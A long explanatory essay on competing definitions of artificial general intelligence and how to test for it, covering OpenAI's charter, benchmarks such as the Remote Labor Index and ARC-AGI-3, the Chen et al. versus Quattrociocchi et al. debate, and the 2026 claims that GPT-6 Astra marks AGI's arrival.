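The standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", is harder to check than it sounds, because a statistician would first have to decide what to count.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or money. In a town where 70 people do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and 30 do desk jobs for $100,000, a machine that outperforms all the desk workers would cover 30% of the jobs but 59% of the wages. It would be AGI if "most" refers to money, but not if it refers to jobs. Anyone doing the count must also choose a date because, as Altman objects, the nature of work keeps changing. Some abilities may not have a clear price. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they grant that a talented artist may sell books and a perceptive manager may become a successful chief executive.

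The charter also does not specify which humans the machine must outperform. Morris and colleagues equate its standard with the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but it could equally refer to the typical worker. The charter does not mention cost either. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that can do human work regardless of cost from one that can do it as cheaply as a person. A system that did an accountant's job superbly for $10,000 a day would be a major scientific achievement, but it would not replace accountants.

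Read literally, the charter includes physical work such as roofing and dishwashing, since people pay for it. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, as a company may leave a hard problem until later. The charter's wording could describe a system that outperforms typical office workers at any cost, or one that outperforms the best people in most jobs of every kind for less than their wages. The first could exist long before the second, so the choice of reading matters a great deal.

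OpenAI has not settled these questions since. It published new principles in April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that they put less weight on AGI than the charter had. OpenAI also promised in them to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

A financial target would be easier to check. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft included a $100 billion profit threshold, and Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like that Suleyman's test is a long task with many steps, but object that it covers much less than the charter and rewards only profit. Someone could pass it through lucky speculation, and people who excel at other work, such as nursing, might well fail.

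### How much work machines can do

Measuring progress towards the charter's standard requires measuring work, but researchers have mostly measured individual tasks. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation consists of tasks that AI could do or speed up. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) examines what such scores measure and what they miss. One difficulty is that a job is more than a list of tasks. If a project has twenty steps and a machine does each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 36% of projects without a mistake. Each step would look highly automatable, but a client would still have reason to hire a person.

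*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That same month Hendrycks, one of the project's leaders, published with another group the definition by which GPT-5 scored 57%. Together the results suggest that a model could have more than half of the listed mental abilities and still fail at almost all of this work.

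The 2.5% figure is for the agents of 2025, and the tools have changed a lot since. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to figures the AGI Society collected from OpenAI. Remote workers need that skill, but having it doesn't show that a system can do their jobs. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't prove that a system meets the charter's standard. Freelance projects come with a written brief and end with a delivered file, but an employee often has to find out what needs doing, and many jobs can't be done remotely.

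A researcher at Epoch AI gave AI tasks from the researcher's own job and counted an attempt as a success if the first result was good enough to use. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for a complex economic model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced a page that worked but had many factual errors and missing parts. The researcher put the chance of success at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. A test based on one person's job is weak evidence about the economy, but someone who does a job knows which mistakes make the work useless, and outsiders who score occupations from a list may not.

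### A scale instead of a line

Morris and colleagues tried to place the rival standards on a single scale. They think many existing definitions, including Suleyman's, belong at its "Competent" level, that of the median skilled adult. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard lower, at "Emerging", and OpenAI's charter two levels above Competent, at "Exceptional". Two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI could then settle the dispute by agreeing that it is Competent but not Exceptional.

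To reach a level, a system only has to demonstrate the ability. It doesn't have to be deployed, because laws or customers might keep a capable machine out of use for reasons unrelated to its ability. But Morris and colleagues also want tests to resemble real use, and the two aims can conflict when a system's performance depends on the user's skill. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. They added that it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users found it hard to write instructions that brought out its best work.

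Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a valuable starting point but replace its two grades of breadth with a finer scale. A system at level 1 has mastered one task, at level 2 it can handle a family of related tasks, and at level 3 it can handle several kinds of task. At level 4 it can handle most kinds of human cognitive task, and at level 5 all of them.

This puts AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, at level 1 and Waymo's self-driving car at level 2, whereas the grid would class both as narrow. It also gives "most" and "all" separate levels, so people no longer have to argue over which of them deserves the name. It is less helpful for comparing chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3, and their levels include no standard for how well a system must do each task.

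### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they bet on. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

| Level of ability | Tasks |
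|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

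The rules address several problems that the older tests did not. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to each task within reason, using perhaps $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. An agreed panel of judges decides the bet and may count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could clearly do it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robot hardware.

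The threshold of eight is very high because a system that did all six tasks in the first two rows would still need two from the last, which hardly any human could do. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but not that seven would be evidence against it. This distinction matters because Marcus cited the list in his September 2026 reply to Jensen Huang, as the AGI Society notes.

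Marcus had earlier set an easier standard. In 2022 he drafted a $100,000 bet over Elon Musk's predictions, with five tasks he had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Marcus (2022) required AI to do at least three of them before anyone could call it AGI. Four of the five, on films, novels, code and proofs, reappear among the ten tasks in the later bet, and the fifth was cooking. A system that could do just those four would have met the 2022 standard but would complete only four of the later ten. Marcus can reply that the later list also drew on his criteria for matching leading humans, a higher target than AGI. But anyone who uses both lists as standards for AGI has to explain why the second is so much harder.

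### How tests age

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Few people called Deep Blue general after its victory in 1997. It could not play any other game without substantial reprogramming. Another IBM system, Watson, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Adams and colleagues pointed out that moving it to insurance or call-centre work would also take significant reprogramming. MIRI makes a similar point about self-driving cars. An AI researcher of the 1960s might have taken them for a sign of AGI, but Google's engineers made theirs work partly by mapping almost every road in advance.

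Each of these machines had the skill but lacked the broader abilities that the skill would suggest in a person. Newer tests stop being useful sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release.

When a machine passes a test but still doesn't seem general, the test's supporters must either accept the result or change the test. Accepting it would make GPT-4.5 intelligent in Turing's sense because it imitated a teenager convincingly for five minutes. If they change the test, critics will accuse them of changing the standard because they disliked the result.

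Changing a test after a machine passes it is easier to defend if the critic can say what ability the test was meant to measure and how the machine passed without it. Newell, Shaw and Simon warned in the same 1958 paper that chess might be solved by a trick, a device as unlike human thinking as the wheel is unlike the leg. Someone who had accepted that warning could drop chess as a test after Deep Blue without inventing a new excuse. Someone who now wants a longer imitation game can point to the interrogators who hardly ever asked a question that needed reasoning. It is much harder to defend rejecting every test after a machine passes it without ever naming a result that would be enough.

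Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A system falls short of a level if testers can find tasks that people typically do but it can't do adequately. It reaches the level once its remaining failures are too rare and peculiar to matter in practice. They expect the required pass rate to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though they fail at some tasks.

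A living benchmark would be harder to beat with a trick, but its results would be less clear-cut. Anyone can see whether a robot has made coffee, but it takes judgement to decide whether a failure is too peculiar to matter. A company that wants to announce AGI would probably decide differently from a critic who found the failure.

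## Has AGI arrived by earlier standards?

Some people think machines already have what "general intelligence" originally meant, so they see no point in waiting for another test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this claim about the early versions of ChatGPT and its rivals. They compared these models to ENIAC, built in 1945 and now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but it was general in a way that earlier machines were not, because it could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them and choose between them. The two authors expected the chatbots of 2023 to be recognised in the same way as the first examples of AGI, even though they invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

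The essay lists five kinds of breadth. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, did many kinds of task, could work with images and sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could take instruction. The last matters most, because engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance, even if there are several, while a language model can take up a new task from a description or a few examples. Its range of possible tasks is therefore whatever a person can describe. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", defined as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

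One weakness in the comparison with ENIAC is that ENIAC was slower than a modern computer but could get the same answer to a sum, whereas a chatbot may get it wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that models which passed law and medical exams were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors, yet they also said the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, put into words and score. Both statements can be true only if "competent" sets a fairly low bar. About a week later, Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true.

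In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas restated the argument to Musser, calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains general ability. Predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas sees no such separation in language models. He also points out that they can use other software where they are weak.

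He is less categorical elsewhere. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab in early 2026, he said that a Google chatbot had convinced him in 2021, when it wrote short working programs that were not in its training data and explained why jokes were funny. But he also said that letting models read longer texts had not given them a long-term memory. The summary of *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a September essay he co-wrote, puts AGI in the future and sets a much higher standard than the one he thinks machines met years ago. According to the summary, AGI "may arrive" through societies of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

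### The case from fair comparison

The fullest version of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. In it, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, answer yes and call the evidence clear. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They require strong performance across a range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They draw no exact line because they think people can judge clear cases without one, recognising that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

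They then reject four requirements that people impose on general intelligence, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for their university. They argue that a general intelligence need not be perfect, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality, or master every task, since nobody does. It also need not work like a human mind or be superintelligent. Chen told Johnson that people often confuse superintelligence with general intelligence.

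The evidence comes in three tiers, each more demanding than the one before.

| Tier | What it takes | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert level | Gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people achieve it |

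No single result in the table is decisive, so the argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best account for all the evidence together. Chen and colleagues say that people already reason this way about each other. People judge whether a colleague understands her work by what she says, what she does and how she solves problems, without looking inside her head. They usually have much weaker evidence than language models have provided, so demanding more from a machine would, in the paper's view, be a double standard.

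The comparison with individuals is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it leaves out the ability to learn. A nurse who knows no law still has general intelligence, partly because she could go to law school. If the standard is one ordinary person, a machine needs fewer skills than the whole of humanity has, but it should also be able to learn the ones it lacks. AI's uneven abilities are another difficulty. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd looked at the most prominent definitions in early 2026 and concluded that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than nearly all humans at others. Chen and colleagues don't specify how many of those failures "almost all" allows.

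### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Chen and colleagues reply to several objections, including that a machine without a body can't be generally intelligent. They say people would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and spoke to them only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that the demand for a body reflects a human-centred bias.

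The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because Chen and colleagues' own definition is human-centred. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans do, and controlling a body is one of them, then the alien may be intelligent without being an AGI. Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that it is one of the few tasks that "almost all" lets a machine miss. Either answer would make their position consistent, but the exclusion of bodies would then follow from how they chose to define the term, and people who define it differently would not be showing bias.

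Another commenter, Will Conner, thought they had missed the serious version of the objection, which is that a generally intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adjust. Having a body is the usual way to do that. Many people believe this version, while few believe that intelligence needs a human body. Hawking is a poor counterexample, since he had a body and a lifetime of such feedback.

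Chen and colleagues conceded that language models did not form independent goals, and that even AI agents typically acted only when a user gave them a task. But they compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. Such an oracle would be intelligent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that people who call current models AGI confuse competence with agency, but Chen and colleagues explicitly separate the two. The oracle would still not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

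Language models need vast amounts of text to learn concepts, while children learn them from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner would be the better choice to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, and people like Chollet use "general intelligence" to refer to that difference in learning speed.

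### Same answers, different processes

*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the longer version of a short reply that Nature later published. They say that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks", including ones new to the system. In their view, Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on tests. They argue that current models fall short of the original standard because they lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, depend on people to set up and correct their work, and may fail when someone rewords a question.

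Quattrociocchi and colleagues distrust test scores for several reasons. A benchmark tests one skill apart from the circumstances in which people use it. Developers also train models on benchmark questions or close imitations. In a 2025 study of medical AI that they cite, models still answered correctly without information that should have been essential, yet became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the key input must be relying on something else, perhaps patterns in how examiners write questions. They add that one economist expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence.

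The medical result is better evidence than the economic one, because a productivity forecast depends on how fast firms adopt a technology, how much they pay for it and which jobs they change, as well as on what the technology can do.

Their deeper objection is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not show abstract or flexible reasoning beyond that task. They also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even if the input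 included a statement that the matter was uncertain.

This is a real weakness that matters to anyone relying on a model's advice, but it is a difference in behaviour. The researchers found it by looking at confidence as well as final ratings. It shows that the first comparison was too coarse, and doesn't support the further claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that similar behaviour gives no insight into the underlying process. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take roughly this position. They reject any demand that a machine be built in a particular way, and say that if passing a test isn't enough, critics should improve the test.

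The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better argument for looking beyond behaviour. He notes that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers. He thinks people judge each other partly by behaviour and partly by knowing that the other person is human and has no hidden help. A shopper can safely recognise a real apple at a glance, unless they know that the shop also stocks convincing imitations. Engineers built language models to produce human-like text, so Maudlin thinks the same text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could find out that a machine has it. Someone who defines general intelligence purely by what a system can do could still want to know how it works, because that helps to predict what it will do in untested situations.

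A further letter in Nature, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), takes the argument too far. Vannacci argues that people already know language models produce their answers by statistically predicting the next piece of text, so there is no need to suppose that the models understand anything. He would accept AGI only if a machine's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour, a condition no working computer could meet. But a correct description of a system's mechanism is compatible with a correct description of its abilities. If neuroscientists one day fully explained how neurons produce speech, nobody would conclude that people had never understood what they were saying.

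### What the early texts required

Both sides appeal to history. Chen and colleagues write that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the original standard "remained broadly stable for many years" before others weakened it.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, according to The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* Oxford University Press (2024) quotes Nils Nilsson's early description of the field's real prize as machines that can do most of the things humans do, specifically those that people think require intelligence.

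| Early text | What it requires | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Doing well in a typed conversation | Chen and colleagues |
| Simon, 1965 | Doing any work that people can do | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few areas of intellect beyond machines | Chen and colleagues |
| Newell and Simon, 1976 | Behaviour that suits the system's own ends in any real situation | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
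| Gubrud, 1997 | Acquiring general knowledge and replacing human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation | Quattrociocchi and colleagues on range; Chen and colleagues on process |
| Voss, 2002 | The ability to learn anything | Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
| Wang and Goertzel, 2007 | The potential to solve any problem, given proper experience | Mostly Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
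| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Quattrociocchi and colleagues on range; Chen and colleagues on process |
| Nilsson, as quoted above | Most human activities that seem to need intelligence | Chen and colleagues |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about the people who made AGI the name of a research field. Voss, Wang and Goertzel cared about learning and new situations, and none of them defined AGI by test scores. But the term had no stable meaning, since the editors of the first workshop's proceedings thought it too early to say which conception of intelligence was correct. Simon measured machines by human work in 1965, and Gubrud's 1997 definition relied in part on the same idea, so it did not begin as a late commercial redefinition.

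The early texts also give little support to the objection about processes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, but that formula adds up rewards regardless of how an agent earns them. The rewards come from the environment, so the agent doesn't need its own goals either. Gubrud said outright that his machines need not resemble the brain.

Turing's work supports Chen and colleagues less than they suggest. He proposed his game to avoid defining thought, and did not offer it as a standard for general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out on Daily Nous that, despite its title, Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and often use to mean superintelligence. The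 post answers their question with yes in one sense and no in another.

Wang and Goertzel's definition is the hardest to apply, because so much depends on what "given proper experience" means. If a company's retraining counts as experience, there is a good case that today's models meet the definition, since developers have extended them to one field after another. But a model that forgets each conversation does badly if it has to learn from its own experience after release.

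### When solved tasks stop counting

People who think AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in AI research, in which a problem stops counting as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. Researchers now call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the shortest version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a similar view from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people downgrade tasks that machines have mastered to mechanical abilities so they can keep seeing humans as special.

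Some of this downgrading is sound reasoning. Suppose that before 1997 someone gave a new chess computer a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. She thought a general machine would certainly beat the world champion and a narrow one had a 1% chance. If she learned only that the machine won, she should raise her estimate to about 92%. But she also learns that the winner, Deep Blue, can't play any other game. She now knows that narrow machines can win at chess, so when the next chess computer wins, she should still give it about a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. She means the same thing by intelligence as before but has learned that winning at chess is a poor indicator of it.

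She would be acting in bad faith if she dropped chess only because a machine had won. Someone who says that a task needs no intelligence because a computer did it is using a rule that no computer can satisfy. Vannacci's condition comes close to such a rule, though he states it openly and applies it to every machine in advance.

Optimists have also been accused of moving the goalposts. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) described Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's own essay as "a maze of hype and moving goalposts", and Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise accuse optimists of lowering the standard. Anyone who relaxes a standard should explain why, just as someone who drops a test should.

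Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also suggest four reasons people resist calling the models AGI: healthy doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that experts resist more than the public does, and suggested, "a little cynically", that clever researchers may be invested in being exceptional. Some may be, but experts also know more about how a test can mislead. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president of Google, has interests of his own, and motives on either side are weak evidence of what the models can do.

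### What changed during 2026

Some factual premises of the exchange in Nature were outdated by the end of the year. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They said the models mostly searched through existing techniques and recombined them, and some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. This was reasonable at the time. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* quoted a new paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems that called them "low-hanging fruit" that the right expert could easily have dealt with.

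The Riemann hypothesis was a famous problem that had been open since 1859, and a proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows roughly as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. Many researchers had expected *n*<sup>2</sup>. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). These proofs may also combine known techniques, as many human proofs do, but obscurity no longer explains AI's success in mathematics. In mathematics, at least, models have begun to reach the tier that Chen and colleagues called superhuman.

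The complaint about long tasks is also out of date, since models now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The concession by Chen and colleagues that AI agents typically wait for a user to start them is out of date too. According to a December report in Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI now sells personal agents called Dots that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user has connected.

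Opinion inside the industry also moved. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. By September, his company, Google DeepMind, was saying that AGI was close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

Other premises have held up better. In August, *Six misconceptions about large language models* still listed a body and lasting learning from experience among the things models lacked. Most companies also still report no effect of AI on their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% reported any effect, the same share as before.

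### Whether an old meaning binds

A friend of the Scientific American writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have judged today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show that AI meets a standard from 1995, because what people would have inferred from a performance can differ from what they meant by intelligence. In 1995, anyone who could discuss law, write software and explain a joke could also remember the conversation the next day. A visitor from that year would probably assume the same of a chatbot, and might change their mind if they learned otherwise.

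In *Winter Garden*, the writer Robin Sloan says that AGI is here, but distinguishes the "immediate generality" of large models, which can attempt almost anything right away, from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person who keeps working on a problem until they solve it. Chen and colleagues mostly have evidence of immediate generality, while the early AGI researchers were mostly interested in eventual generality.

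Even if historians agreed on the original meaning of AGI, nobody today would have to use it. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. But a claim that relies on an old meaning has to be judged by that meaning. Simon's 1965 forecast has to be judged by what he meant by "work", and a claim that Turing's machines have arrived has to be judged by what Turing described. So if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that Chen and colleagues changed the definition, it follows that the two groups mean different things by AGI, but not that the models can't do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can.

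The two groups would still disagree if they stopped using the term "AGI". Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect models that do well on familiar problems to become unreliable when circumstances change, while Chen and colleagues think the models succeed so broadly that general competence is the best explanation. Researchers can investigate this disagreement by changing the circumstances and observing how the models perform.

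## Can test results show a general capacity? The case of GPT-6 Astra

Test results are useful here only if good performance is evidence of a wider ability. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that it need not be. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would do well in Turing's imitation game, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

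### The size of the table

Tim Maudlin used the same idea against Chen and colleagues in February 2026. The usual reply is that nobody could build the lookup table. If an interrogator makes fifteen remarks and has a million sensible choices each time, the table needs 10<sup>90</sup> entries, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real machine has to rely on rules or patterns that each cover many cases, so it must generalise.

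Maudlin thinks the size of the table is irrelevant. He told another reader of Daily Nous that the example shows an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, and that how large such a system must be is a separate question. He thinks language models now show that it can be far smaller than the universe, since they produce mostly good replies. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The table is a good reason to doubt that intelligence just *means* giving the right answers, but it is much less help in judging a machine too small to contain it.

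The reply about size also assumes that the machine's makers don't know the questions. A table for an exam of 200 leaked questions needs only 200 entries. Likewise, in a video game whose rules never vary, a list of key presses that won once will win every time. If the questions are secret and testers draw them at random from a wide range, memory becomes a poor explanation for success. A machine that had memorised half the range and failed on the rest would have about one chance in a million of getting twenty such questions right.

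A machine that passes a secret test must be generalising, but it can answer an enormous number of new questions and still be narrow. A pocket calculator would pass a secret test of addition, because it correctly adds numbers that nobody has typed in before. How much a pass reveals depends on the range of questions the testers drew from.

### From a score to a capacity

Few real tests are secret enough for this argument to hold, because companies train their models on much of the internet. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published, as *ARC Prize 2025* explains. On ARC-AGI-3, its test made of small video games without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. Training on the public games could explain the gap, but so could the fact that ARC Prize designed the unpublished games to be different. The unpublished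 games are also not completely secret, because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test a model that runs there. This is a reason to keep writing new games, though it does not show that any company has trained on the old ones.

ARC-AGI-3 also tests a limited range of tasks. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize acknowledges that this leaves out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. For example, a manager whose best employee has just resigned has no fixed list of options and may not know for a year whether she chose the right one.

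Both problems threaten a test's construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. It adds that a weak link between a task and the ability it is meant to represent can misdirect research and policy if no one notices it.

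One sign of a weak link is a score that changes a lot when something apparently irrelevant changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports such a case. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. In July, OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings changed, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. From ARC Prize's records, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

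Whether those settings are irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test. If ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure learning, a harness that discards what a model has just worked out makes the score partly a measure of something else. Identical conditions matter more if the test is meant to compare companies' models. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its harness by saying that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but five weeks later ARC Prize found an even larger gap in its own tests of Astra.

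### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch briefing that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model", Axios reported, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later date its arrival to Astra.

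Brockman was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but he admitted that this had not happened. The closest he came to a criterion was to ask whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether its memories are in the model itself or in notes it writes.

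On Sunday, 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, without hedging, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The head of Crusoe had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia sells those chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. As The Next Web notes, this financial interest helps to explain why the boldest version of the claim came from outside OpenAI, though it doesn't make the claim false.

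Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that Huang had also declared AGI in March, when he defined it to the podcaster Lex Fridman as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Huang didn't mention that definition in September. If models had already met it in March, it cannot explain why AGI would have arrived with Astra. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remained hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

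The AGI Society concluded on 10 September that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web had reported that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the definition it gave, systems generally smarter than humans, is Sam Altman's wording from 2023, not the charter's. Brockman's remarks about fuzziness also fit the AGI Society's account better than The Next Web's.

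Gary Marcus responded to both men. His launch-day post, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus 2026), called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was pleased that Astra seemed to build explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

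Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes that complaint but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet he now pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which few humans could do. The accusation is fair, since the two lists set very different standards. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, which nobody can check because he gave no standard.

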